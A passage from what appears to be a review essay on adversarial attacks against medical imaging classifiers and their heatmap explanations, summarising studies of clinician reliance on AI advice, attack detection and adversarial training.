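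The study doesn't measure how often doctors would catch a wrong diagnosis, because the readers judged only whether each image was real. The attack also changed the images far more than a typical label-flipping perturbation does. A radiologist who believed an altered mammogram was real might agree with the classifier because she could see the inserted tumour herself.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the diagnosis itself. The attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct each X-ray, and adjusts the text input that guides the generator until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The researchers then checked whether a clinician's reading of the X-ray had changed.

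| | Atelectasis only | 15 diseases |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the attack, three classifiers | 0.68–0.79 | 0.78–0.83 |
| AUC after the attack | 0.39–0.56 | 0.44–0.49 |
| Images on which the clinician's reading stayed the same | 95.9% | 73.8% |

For atelectasis, the classifiers did roughly as badly as guessing or worse, while the clinician almost always gave the same reading as before. This supports the idea that a doctor who reads the X-ray independently could contradict a flipped label.

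The 15-disease result is less clear. The clinician's reading changed for about a quarter of the images, and on those X-rays the attack may have altered the visible signs of disease as well as the classifier's output. Some readings may also have changed through ordinary inconsistency, like that of the radiologist who checked the same CheXpert labels twice. Pal and colleagues seem to have used a single clinician, and they recommend repeating the assessment with several radiologists.

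Neither study shows what a doctor does when the wrong label is already on the screen. She may defer to it, or she may see the image too late. Pal and colleagues point out that hospitals use AI to decide which scans radiologists read first. An attack that changes only the explanation doesn't affect that order, but a flipped label can move a patient with a pneumothorax to the bottom of the list, and the delay can do harm even if the radiologist eventually overrules the software.

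### A worked example with invented numbers

An attack that causes fewer errors per case can still cause more errors in total if it lasts longer. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the software's original advice is always correct.

Suppose an attacker flips labels for 100 cases before someone notices, and doctors accept the wrong label in 60% of them. That causes

100 × 60% = 60 errors.

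Another attacker distorts only the explanations, and nobody notices for 1,000 cases. Because of the strange heatmaps, doctors reject the advice in 10% of cases. Half of these rejections lead to a wrong decision, while in the other half the doctor reaches the right answer on her own. In addition, 200 of the patients need a procedure at a specific location, and for a quarter of them the doctor follows the false one. The total is

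1,000 × 10% × 50% + 200 × 25% = 50 + 50 = 100 errors.

The label-flipping attack causes 0.6 errors per case, and the explanation-only attack causes 0.1. The explanation-only attack does more total damage only because it lasts ten times as long. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, for label flipping to become the worse attack.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Label flips are worse if it is |
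|---|---|---|
| Cases before someone notices the flips | 100 | 167 or more |
| Cases before someone notices the distorted explanations | 1,000 | below 600 |
| Correct advice that doctors reject | 10% | below 2% |
| Rejections that lead to a wrong decision | 50% | below 10% |
| Patients who need a location | 200 | below 40 |
| Those whose doctor follows the false location | 25% | below 5% |
| Harm from an explanation error, compared with a flip error | equal | below 60% |

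Even if doctors accepted every flipped label, the two attacks would only tie, so changing the acceptance rate can't reverse the order on its own. Changing the relative harm of the errors easily could, because a biopsy in the wrong place may mean a second biopsy a week later, while a missed cancer may go untreated for a year.

The assumption that nobody notices for 1,000 cases is also doubtful. Doctors reject the advice in 100 of those cases, and some of them would probably complain. Even if each rejection had only a 1% chance of leading to a report, there would be a 63% chance of at least one report over the 1,000 cases. The chance of one within the first 600, early enough for the label-flipping attack to be the worse of the two, would be 45%.

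The same heatmap is also unlikely to cause both kinds of error. A heatmap over the shoulder may make a doctor reject the advice, but she won't put a biopsy needle there. If the heatmap is slightly to one side of the tumour, she may misplace the needle without doubting the diagnosis. An attacker who wants the attack to last would choose the believable heatmap and give up most of the 50 errors from rejected advice. The 50 location errors would be fewer than the 60 from label flips, unless the attack lasted more than 1,200 cases.

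### Who would attack an explanation?

The example also requires an attacker who wants to distort explanations and can do so. Zhou and colleagues list financial gain, insurance fraud and favourable clinical trial results among the motives for attacking medical AI. Changing the diagnosis usually serves these aims better than changing the heatmap. For instance, a clinic that wants to bill for unnecessary treatment needs the software to report a disease.

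The most plausible attacker may be a developer who wants to get a flawed model past an auditor. The developer has a financial motive and full access to the model, and wants the labels to stay unchanged because a drop in accuracy would attract attention. A competitor might also distort a product's heatmaps to discourage doctors from using it, but would find it harder to get access.

Pal and colleagues write that an outsider could alter images before they reach the model, break into the computers that process them, or intercept them between systems. They expect the threat to grow as hospitals connect AI to cloud services and scan archives. But most explanation-only attacks require knowledge of the model as well as access to the images. Fang and Choromanska's attacker gets around both requirements by publishing a tampered model and waiting for someone to use it.

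An explanation can also change without anyone intending it. This happened after a failed label flip on a breast ultrasound image and after JPEG compression in Repetto and colleagues' tests. An explanation that marks the wrong location misleads a doctor who follows it just as much whether an attacker or compression caused the error.

All the explanation-only attacks described so far took place in research experiments, none of them against a working hospital system. If hospitals check only accuracy, they could miss such attacks, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how common they are.

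### Heatmaps are often wrong without an attack

An attack on heatmaps does less harm if they already point to the wrong place. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two large chest X-ray datasets, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. It compared the heatmaps with regions marked by experts, using the area under the precision–recall curve. The score is high when a heatmap covers all of the abnormality and little else, and a perfect heatmap scores 1.

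They also scored a map made by averaging the expert markings from other patients. It is the same for every X-ray, so it contains no information about the patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Eight saliency methods | 0.02–0.22 | 0.16–0.52 |
| The same average map for every patient | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| A network trained to find the location | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Only XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of the image, did significantly better than the average map on either dataset. Grad-CAM was no better than the average map for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia.

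XRAI failed a different test, in which Arun and colleagues replaced the model's trained parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, until everything it had learned was erased. A heatmap that reflects the model should change completely, but XRAI's kept too much of its original structure on both datasets. Part of XRAI's accuracy may therefore come from the shapes in the X-ray rather than from what the model had learned.

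The researchers also trained the same network twice and compared the two copies' heatmaps. For pneumothorax, the average SSIM was between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the method. The explanation-only attack on CheXpert X-rays left an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.54. The comparison is rough because the datasets and methods differ, but it suggests that retraining a model can change its heatmaps about as much as an attack does.

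Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines and found that Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complex shapes, which are the ones a doctor would most need help locating. Across ten findings, its overlap with the correct area was on average 24% worse than that of a separate group of radiologists, and for lung lesions it was 76% worse. But Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two findings, and its heatmaps tended to be more accurate when the model was confident. An attacker can therefore do the most additional damage to heatmaps for confident predictions, which are also the most likely to be correct.

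Three-dimensional scans can be even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional network. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan, and none highlighted the core of the lesion.

These results weaken the case that attacks add much harm. In the worked example, suppose doctors would have followed a wrong location for 15% of the 200 patients even without an attack. The attack then raises that share to 25% and adds 20 errors instead of 50, so its total falls to 70. If the original rate was 20%, the attack adds only 10 errors and its total is 60, the same as for label flips.

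An attacker, however, can choose the error. Ordinary heatmap errors vary from patient to patient, while a tampered model could consistently direct attention away from one part of the lung. Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to show a location use a model trained for that purpose. This would help with ordinary errors, but an attacker could target that model too.

### Would it be better if doctors didn't trust explanations?

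Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, question whether explanations should influence decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing models rigorously on both the developer's data and outside data, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Babic and colleagues take a similar view, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, and use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an explanation added after the fact has made a model easier to understand.

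On this view, an attack that makes doctors distrust heatmaps helps them. Some doctors may already be sceptical. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the explanations they tried. One complained that the map showed where the AI was looking but not how confident it was. But Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated one kind of saliency map highly, even though it had failed some of the tests Arun and colleagues ran.

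The argument works only if doctors stop trusting the heatmap and keep trusting the label. In the worked example, both sources of error would then disappear. But a doctor who sees a heatmap over the wrong organ may conclude that the whole system is faulty and reject its correct diagnoses too. Experiments on how clinicians rely on AI advice could show which of these happens.

Ghassemi and colleagues' remedy would also help an auditor. The pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains would do badly on X-rays of patients without drains, so testing it on those patients would expose the fault without the auditor needing an explanation from the AI. But accuracy tests can't detect an attack that changes only the heatmaps, so a hospital that still shows its doctors heatmaps has to test the heatmaps as well.

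## Do clinicians rely less on correct advice when its explanation looks wrong?

Clinicians probably rely less on correct advice when its explanation looks wrong, but the size of the effect depends on the type of explanation and how well the reader knows the task. In two experiments, people who weren't clinicians followed correct advice less often when it came with some kinds of wrong explanation. A study of doctors and medical students suggests the same for heatmaps, although its main result combines correct and incorrect advice. None of these experiments used explanations that an attacker had distorted.

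### The prediction and its rivals

A wrong explanation may make people follow correct advice less often. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) warns that users might not accept correct advice if its explanation is inadequate. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that unfaithful explanations can make people distrust good output. Both claims are arguments rather than experimental results.

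A rival prediction is that a wrong explanation makes no difference because people look only at the label and the image. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. The predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanations improved accuracy further. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change that.

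This result supports the rival view less than it seems to, because the experiment compared having an explanation with having none. The benefit of good explanations could have offset the harm from bad ones, leaving an average effect near zero.

The other competing hypothesis is that any explanation reassures people, even a bad one. The evidence is split. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, cite three studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, and two in which nonsensical or inaccurate explanations lowered it.

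To decide between these predictions, an experiment has to vary the correctness of the advice separately from that of the explanation. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) name the four combinations in *Fool Me Once?* and illustrate them with chest X-rays.

| | Mostly correct explanation | Mostly incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | Convincing: the software correctly reports pneumonia and gives sound reasons. | Confusing: the software correctly reports aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but the explanation is poor. |
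| Incorrect advice | Misleading: the software wrongly reports bleeding into the air sacs, with an explanation that radiologists rated highly. | Revealing: the software wrongly reports atelectasis, and the poor explanation helps the doctor notice. |

An explanation-only attack on a correct label replaces a convincing explanation with a confusing one. Testing whether clinicians then rely less on the advice means comparing their reliance on correct advice under the two kinds of explanation. Many studies don't isolate that difference. The first part of *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, included low-quality explanations for only two bird pictures, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice, which is too few for a comparison.

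### How to measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases where a person's final answer matches the advice. But agreement includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without advice. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice and record whether the person changes their answer.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, use two measures of this kind, which they take from earlier work:

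- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right. It is the share of these in which she switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where her first answer is right and the advice is wrong. It is the share of these in which she keeps her answer.

Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays with software that is right every time. On her own, she gets 80 right. When the heatmaps look sensible, she accepts the software's correction on 16 of the other 20, and when they look strange, she accepts it on 10. Her agreement with the software falls from 96% to 90%, while her relative AI reliance, the share of her initial errors that she corrects on its advice, falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Both drops come from the same six patients, but the second shows more clearly how often she rejected advice she needed.

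However, relative AI reliance leaves out the 80 X-rays that she read correctly at first. If a strange heatmap made her abandon a correct answer, the measure wouldn't change. A thorough study would report these cases too.

Stated trust can differ from both measures. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants believed that the software with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the software with written explanations, although both used the same image classifier and were equally accurate. Yet the participants' own accuracy over all the images was not significantly different with heatmaps.

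### Birdwatchers and wrong explanations

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and an online research platform, and asked them to identify birds. They used a short quiz to classify 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts. Each participant named the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with the AI's advice and an explanation. The advice and the explanation could each be correct or incorrect, and each of the four combinations appeared three times.

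Some participants got a written explanation that described the bird's features. Others got three photographs of birds the model identified as similar. The researchers counted a written explanation as incorrect if it didn't fit the species the AI had named, and a set of photographs as incorrect if at least two of the three showed other species.

The table gives relative AI reliance, which covers only cases where the advice was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the explanation's correctness made no difference.

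| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, photographs | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Experts, photographs | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Non-experts, text | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

For experts who read text, the gap was only 0.07, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The paper's wording implies that incorrect explanations lowered both the experts' reliance on correct advice and their resistance to incorrect advice, but only one of these can be true given the plotted averages.

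The results with photographs support the prediction for non-experts, while the results with text fit the rival prediction that wrong explanations make no difference. This may be because the photographs were easier to check. A non-expert who sees three birds that look nothing like the one in front of her has reason to doubt the label. But if a sentence wrongly says a species has a grey head, only a reader who already knows the species will notice.

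If that is right, a heatmap over the shoulder should make clinicians rely less on the advice, as the mismatched photographs did, but one over the wrong part of the lung might have as little effect as the incorrect sentences did.

The results also suggest that participants sometimes abandoned correct answers. Across correct and incorrect advice, non-experts who read text explanations got 49% of images right when the explanations were correct and 37% when they were incorrect, but their relative AI reliance hardly changed. If they had accepted 86% of the corrections they needed and kept every correct first answer, they would have got at least 86% of the images with correct advice right. Half the images had correct advice, so their overall accuracy would have been at least 43%, not 37%. Either some people gave up correct answers after reading an incorrect explanation, or the averages for accuracy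 and reliance weight participants differently.

### When the advice is always correct

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested only correct AI advice. They recruited members of the public in the United States through an online platform, and 160 remained in the analysis, 40 in each of four groups. Participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's advice. The other two saw the same advice with a written explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was correct for one group and incorrect for the other.

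The incorrect explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but belonged to a different style. Participants couldn't spot the mistake from the photograph alone, but they could open a description of each style and compare.

| | Buildings classified correctly | Stated trust in AI | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 44.7% | 65.4% |
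| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 48.8% | 72.5% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 47.1% | 63.3% |

Because the advice was always right, the first column also shows how often people who saw advice gave the answer it recommended. They went against the advice in 7.5% of cases when the explanation was correct and 14.0% when it was incorrect, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). This supports the prediction in a group that knew little about the task.

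Compared with advice alone, though, the incorrect explanations lowered accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An attacker who replaced good explanations with bad ones would therefore lower clinicians' reliance on correct advice, but it might fall only to about the level expected with no explanations. A hospital that removed heatmaps to avoid such attacks could see a similar drop in reliance.

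People who saw incorrect explanations reported slightly more trust than people who saw advice alone, but they followed the advice slightly less often. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations increase trust whether or not they are correct. Though small, these differences give a hospital another reason not to use a staff survey to judge the effect of bad explanations.

Incorrect text can do harm, as this experiment shows, although in the bird study it hardly affected how often non-experts switched to correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues instead measured participants' final answers, which would also reflect any switches from the right style to a wrong one. Their explanations were also longer, at up to three sentences, and participants could consult a description of each style while they decided.

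Baer and colleagues point out another limit of both experiments. A bad explanation could lower people's accuracy with AI help either by making them less likely to follow the advice or by making them misunderstand the task. For instance, a person who reads that curved ironwork is a Georgian feature may reject "Art Nouveau" because she now misunderstands the styles, not because she distrusts the AI. A radiologist already knows what an effusion looks like, so a strange heatmap is less likely to confuse her in this way.

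### Doctors and medical students with chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. They describe their study as the first in a clinical setting to consider whether the advice and the explanation were each correct. They cite earlier work by Gaube and colleagues, who found in 2023 that visual explanations helped doctors who weren't specialists in the task, and by Tang and colleagues, who found that maps of lung nodule locations didn't improve performance.

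Each participant read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. One set came with only the software's advice, and the other three added a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The advice named a single finding, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The software was right on 70% of the X-rays. Three experienced radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much clinically correct information it contained, and the researchers counted explanations with ratings in the lower half as incorrect.

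When only one of the heatmap and the advice was correct, adding the heatmap lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points compared with advice alone. This figure combines the confusing cases, where the advice was right, with the misleading ones, where it was wrong, so it can't by itself confirm that clinicians rely less on correct advice when its explanation looks wrong. If there were equally many of each, a drop of 9.8 points in the misleading cases and no drop in the confusing ones would give the same average.

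When the advice was correct, participants were more accurate the higher the radiologists had rated its explanation, and this pattern was stronger for heatmaps than for text. Being accurate in these cases meant agreeing with the advice, so participants agreed with correct advice less often when the heatmaps were worse.

When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 5.7 points higher with text alone than with the two combined. So participants rejected correct advice more often when it came with a poor heatmap than when it came with poor text. This supports the prediction for heatmaps, but for text it partly supports the rival hypothesis that explanations reassure people regardless of quality.

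Participants who read a highly rated written explanation for incorrect advice were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the advice than participants who saw no explanation. Across all X-rays, participants agreed with the software 67.3% of the time when they had only a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

These doctors saw whatever heatmap Grad-CAM produced for each X-ray, so the study didn't compare good and bad heatmaps for the same image. X-rays with poor heatmaps may be harder to read, which would itself make doctors disagree with the software more often. Kayser and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for each image's difficulty in their statistical model and, when comparing heatmaps with advice alone, by using X-rays with similar explanation ratings. An experiment that altered only the heatmap would avoid the problem completely.

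The confusing heatmaps in this study may also differ from those an attack would produce. Grad-CAM often highlights a broad area that is partly right, whereas an attacker could move the highlight to a corner of the image. A more obvious error might lower reliance further. But this software was wrong on 30% of the X-rays, so the participants had reason to be suspicious. Doctors who use more accurate software might dismiss a strange heatmap as a glitch.

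Specialist radiologists could respond differently. In the bird study, experts accepted far fewer corrections than non-experts, even when the photographs were correct. If radiologists also rely less on the software from the start, there is less reliance for a strange heatmap to remove.

### How wrong does the explanation have to be?

Attack studies report explanation distortion as a number, such as an SSIM of 0.5. Readers may assume that people react in proportion to that number. Baer and colleagues tested a similar assumption with 200 participants. They measured how well participants understood the AI rather than how much they relied on it, but the result still shows how people use explanations of different quality.

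Participants looked at line graphs with a heatmap meant to mark the section that a simulated AI had used to choose between two classes. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's choice on 20 more without feedback. The researchers had invented the AI's rule, so they knew which section mattered. The heatmap's overlap with that section was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

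Participants predicted the AI less accurately at 70% overlap than at 100%. Reducing the overlap to 55% did not lower their accuracy further, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues think this pattern fits a threshold, although their data don't show exactly where it lies.

If reliance works the same way, many measured distortions may be too small to affect a doctor. For example, some distortions in Repetto and colleagues' tests left much the same part of the X-ray highlighted. Above the threshold, making a heatmap even stranger might not help an attacker much.

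An average change can also come from a few people reacting strongly rather than everyone reacting slightly. In this experiment, poorer explanations reduced the number of participants who could predict the AI well, instead of making everyone slightly worse at it. A five-point fall in doctors' average reliance might similarly mean that a few doctors stopped using the software while the rest continued as before. A hospital would respond to that differently than to a small change in everyone's behaviour.

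Participants' ratings of their own experience matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. So a doctor who has seen distorted heatmaps may misjudge how much they have affected her.

### Does one bad explanation affect later cases?

An attack on one patient's heatmap could also make a doctor less likely to accept correct advice for later patients, and even a small effect of this kind could matter more than the effect on the first patient. Suppose a distorted heatmap makes her 10 percentage points less likely to accept a correct label. On average, she accepts 0.1 fewer correct labels. If she is then one percentage point less likely to accept correct advice for each of the next 100 patients, she accepts one fewer on average, which is ten times the initial loss.

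Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied how trust changes over a series of tasks. More than 200 participants saw an AI's answers with written explanations. Some answers were wrong, and for these the researchers had a language model write persuasive explanations, varying features such as tone and the use of citations or statistics. Participants reported nearly the same trust in these explanations as in honest explanations of correct answers.

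Participants' trust in each task depended mainly on the explanation they saw for it, and little on earlier tasks. Their trust gradually fell when they repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and recovered after a run of explanations that weren't misleading. On average, participants trusted AI in general about as much after the study as before, although a notable minority trusted it less.

This suggests that one visible failure has little effect on how people judge later advice, while repeated failures have more. But these failures were wrong answers with convincing explanations, which is almost the opposite of a correct diagnosis with a strange heatmap. The results also cover only the trust people said they had in text. A radiologist who uses the same program every day may remember a heatmap that highlighted the shoulder for longer than a study participant remembers a bad answer to an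 unrelated question.

The X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues can't fill this gap because it was designed to discourage carry-over from one set of X-rays to the next. The researchers told participants that a different AI model had analysed each set of 20 X-rays, scheduled breaks between sets and varied the order of the sets. This made the comparison between explanation types cleaner, but it suppressed the effect that a hospital would want to know about.

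Incorrect explanations can also leave people with wrong ideas about the task itself. After the main part of their experiment, Spitzer and colleagues asked participants to classify more buildings without help and to describe each style. The group that had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6% on the descriptions, significantly less than the 62.4% scored by the group that had seen only the advice.

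The evidence that incorrect explanations made people worse at the task is weaker. People who saw them classified 63.3% of the new buildings correctly, compared with 72.5% in the group with correct explanations, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085). They still did better than the group that had never had AI support. Spitzer and colleagues write that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, but their own test doesn't support a claim that strong. The clinical risk is probably greatest for medical students, who might learn from distorted heatmaps to look for a disease in the wrong place.

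A warning that attackers can manipulate explanations may lead doctors to doubt even accurate heatmaps, and perhaps the labels too, even if they have never seen a bad explanation. None of these experiments tested the effect of a warning on its own. Researchers could do so by warning half of a group of doctors, showing everyone the same unaltered heatmaps, and comparing how often each half accepted the AI's corrections of their mistakes.

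### When is it reasonable to rely less?

A doctor who sees a strange heatmap doesn't know whether the AI's label is correct, so she has to judge from experience how often strange heatmaps accompany wrong labels. In the X-ray study, explanations for incorrect advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations for correct advice, so a poor explanation was evidence that the advice was wrong.

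An example with invented numbers shows how much a strange-looking heatmap should lower a clinician's confidence. Suppose software labels 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, and its heatmap looks strange on 20% of the correctly labeled X-rays and 60% of the incorrectly labeled ones.

| | Correct label | Incorrect label | Share of labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange heatmap | 180 | 60 | 75% |
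| Normal heatmap | 720 | 40 | 95% |

A strange heatmap lowers the chance that the label is correct from 90% to 75%. The doctor is right to be more careful, but if she rejected every label with a strange heatmap, she would reject three correct labels for each error she caught.

Suppose an attacker makes all 1,000 heatmaps look strange. The labels are still right 90% of the time, and a strange heatmap is no longer evidence that a label is wrong. A doctor who doesn't know about the attack will still treat each label as only 75% likely to be right. Her caution is justified by everything she has seen, but it makes her reject correct advice she would otherwise have followed, so an explanation-only attack could work even on a sensible doctor.

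In the bird experiment, experts accepted fewer correct suggestions when the photographs in the explanation were wrong (0.40, down from 0.56), although this difference might be chance. But they also kept their own correct answer more often when the advice was wrong (0.57, up from 0.29), a significant difference. Morrison and colleagues concluded that correct-looking explanations misled experts into accepting bad advice.

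Which effect matters more depends on how often each situation arises. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then in 1,000 cases the software could correct the doctor 180 times and mislead her 80 times. If she reacted to wrong explanations as the bird experts did, she would accept about 29 fewer corrections but resist about 22 more errors, so the overall loss would be small, at about 7 cases. If an attacker distorted explanations only when the label was correct, she would still lose the 29 corrections but would not resist any more errors.

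A strange heatmap can also be a good reason to doubt the software's future labels, even when the current one is right. In their review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Durak and colleagues say that a correct answer based on the wrong part of the image should be treated as an immediate warning sign. For example, the pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains may label one patient correctly but still be wrong about the next.

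A sensible-looking explanation doesn't justify much extra confidence either. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) used label-flipping attacks on everyday photographs and asked online workers whether the new label was relevant to the picture. Five workers judged each photograph, and a label counted as accepted if at least four agreed with it. Workers accepted 22.0% of the labels when they saw the whole photograph, but 30.8% when they saw only the patches that LIME ranked most important.

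Stock and Cisse say the explanations reduced the attack's impact by helping people find whatever in the picture supported the new label. In some photographs, that object really was present. In others, the label looked wrong when people saw the whole picture, but the explanation hid the context that would have shown the error. A doctor's greater agreement with a flipped label would usually be a bad result, but she would normally see the whole X-ray as well as the heatmap, so she would still have that context.

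When two explanation methods disagree, Durak and colleagues advise radiologists to look at validation data, report the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's IT team, and make their own clinical judgement. They advise against picking the explanation that matches the radiologist's intuition. The same approach would suit a strange heatmap. The doctor would examine the X-ray again, accept the diagnosis if the image supported it, and report the heatmap in case other patients were affected. But doctors may not do this without prompting. In the X-ray study, explanation quality had no significant effect on how long participants spent on each image, so there was no sign that a poor heatmap made them look more carefully.

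## Does protecting the label also protect the explanation?

Protecting the label gives the explanation some protection, but a hospital can't assume that protection is enough. In an experiment on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, networks trained to resist label flips also produced steadier heatmaps. Medical studies of similar training found clearer or better-placed heatmaps, which is a different benefit from steadiness. Checking only the label can't detect an attack that changes only the explanation.

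### What monitoring can detect

A monthly accuracy check would miss an explanation-only attack however many patients it covered. Detectors based on the model's score have a similar limit. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds weak random noise to a medical image and runs the classifier again. The noise hardly changes the score for a clean image, but it disrupts an attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes, so the score for an attacked image tends to move back towards the original label. The detector raises an alarm if the score moves by more than two standard deviations of the change seen in clean images.

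The tests covered three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of successful label-flipping attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean images. If one scan in 10,000 were attacked, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each real attack.

The attacks in the test may also have been easier to defend against than real ones. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves an image just past the decision boundary, where noise can most easily push it back. None of the four attacks was designed to resist noise, though Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that such an attack would be hard to build.

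They didn't test explanation-only attacks. These attacks hardly change the score, so the detector would have little change to measure after adding noise. A hospital could instead compare the heatmaps before and after adding noise, but this might also flag clean images, because noise alone can displace most of the top-ranked pixels. Checking the position of the heatmap's bright area would probably cause fewer false alarms.

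### Can a changed heatmap reveal a flipped label?

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that some heatmaps have to change when the label flips. The proof covers methods whose pixel scores add up to the label's score, apart from a fixed scaling factor. These methods include integrated gradients and CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

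Let y be the original label, y′ the wrong one, and I(x, y) the map for label y. Then

½(‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁) ≥ ½(f_y(x) − f_y′(x))

The left side adds up the absolute change at every pixel and averages it over the two maps. The right side is half the margin. Suppose "pleural effusion" scores 6 and "no finding" scores 2, and an attack changes the scores to 3.9 and 4.0. The pixel values in the effusion map must have changed by at least 2.1 in total, and those in the other map by at least 2.0. The average is at least 2.05, just above half the original margin, which is 2.

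A hospital would struggle to use this formula as an alarm, because it compares the altered image's maps with the clean image's maps, and a hospital that receives an altered X-ray has no clean copy. The change can also be invisible on screen. If every value in the effusion map shrinks by 35%, the total falls from 6 to 3.9, but a display that scales each heatmap to its own brightest point shows the same picture as before.

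The check also has to cover the maps for both the true label and the wrong one. In one example, Boopathy and colleagues flipped a photograph's label while keeping the map for the true label as steady as possible. The map for the wrong label changed even more than under an ordinary label-flipping attack. Zhang and colleagues' chest X-ray attack reversed the model's answers but kept the heatmaps similar, so a single displayed map may reveal little.

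An attacker who controls both the label and the explanation can remove the warning that an odd explanation would give. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) forced classifiers of data recorded over time, such as heart traces, to give a chosen wrong label while the explanation stayed close to one they had picked in advance. In one example, a normal heart trace was labelled "abnormal" and the explanation highlighted the stretch they had chosen. Attacks on the label alone tended to spread the highlight widely, which a reader might notice. Wang and colleagues conclude that a stable explanation is a misleading sign of a sound label. Their attacker knew both the classifier and the explanation method.

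A badly chosen score can also miss a change in the heatmap. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, ran two label-flipping attacks on 189 everyday photographs. The stronger one lowered the classifier's accuracy from 89.94% to 45.50%, so at least 84 photographs went from a correct label to a wrong one. The explanation scores hardly moved:

| | No attack | Stronger attack |
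|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 89.94% | 45.50% |
| Grad-CAM overlap with the object | 34.66% | 32.75% |
| LIME overlap with the object | 24.78% | 24.63% |
| SmoothGrad overlap with the object | 19.83% | 19.46% |

Nur and Sadat compared each map with an outline of the object, not with the map from before the attack, so the highlight could move from a dog's head to its tail without changing the score. They also kept only the top 15% of pixels, so the overlap for an object that fills half the picture could never exceed 30%. They suggest that their measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the attacks. That is a better reading of the results than concluding that the explanations were robust.

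### Training a network on attacked images

Adversarial training is a common way to protect the label. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right label anyway. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, used it on medical images as follows:

1. Take a batch of 64 training images with their correct labels.
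2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD, changing no pixel by more than 0.5% of the range from black to white.
3. Give the network the original images and the attacked copies, all with the correct labels.
4. Adjust the network to lower its loss on both, then repeat with the next batch.

The network learns to keep its loss low at the worst nearby point the attack can find, as well as at the image itself. For a small budget ε, the loss at that point is roughly

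loss(x) + ε‖∇loss(x)‖₁ + ½ δᵀHδ

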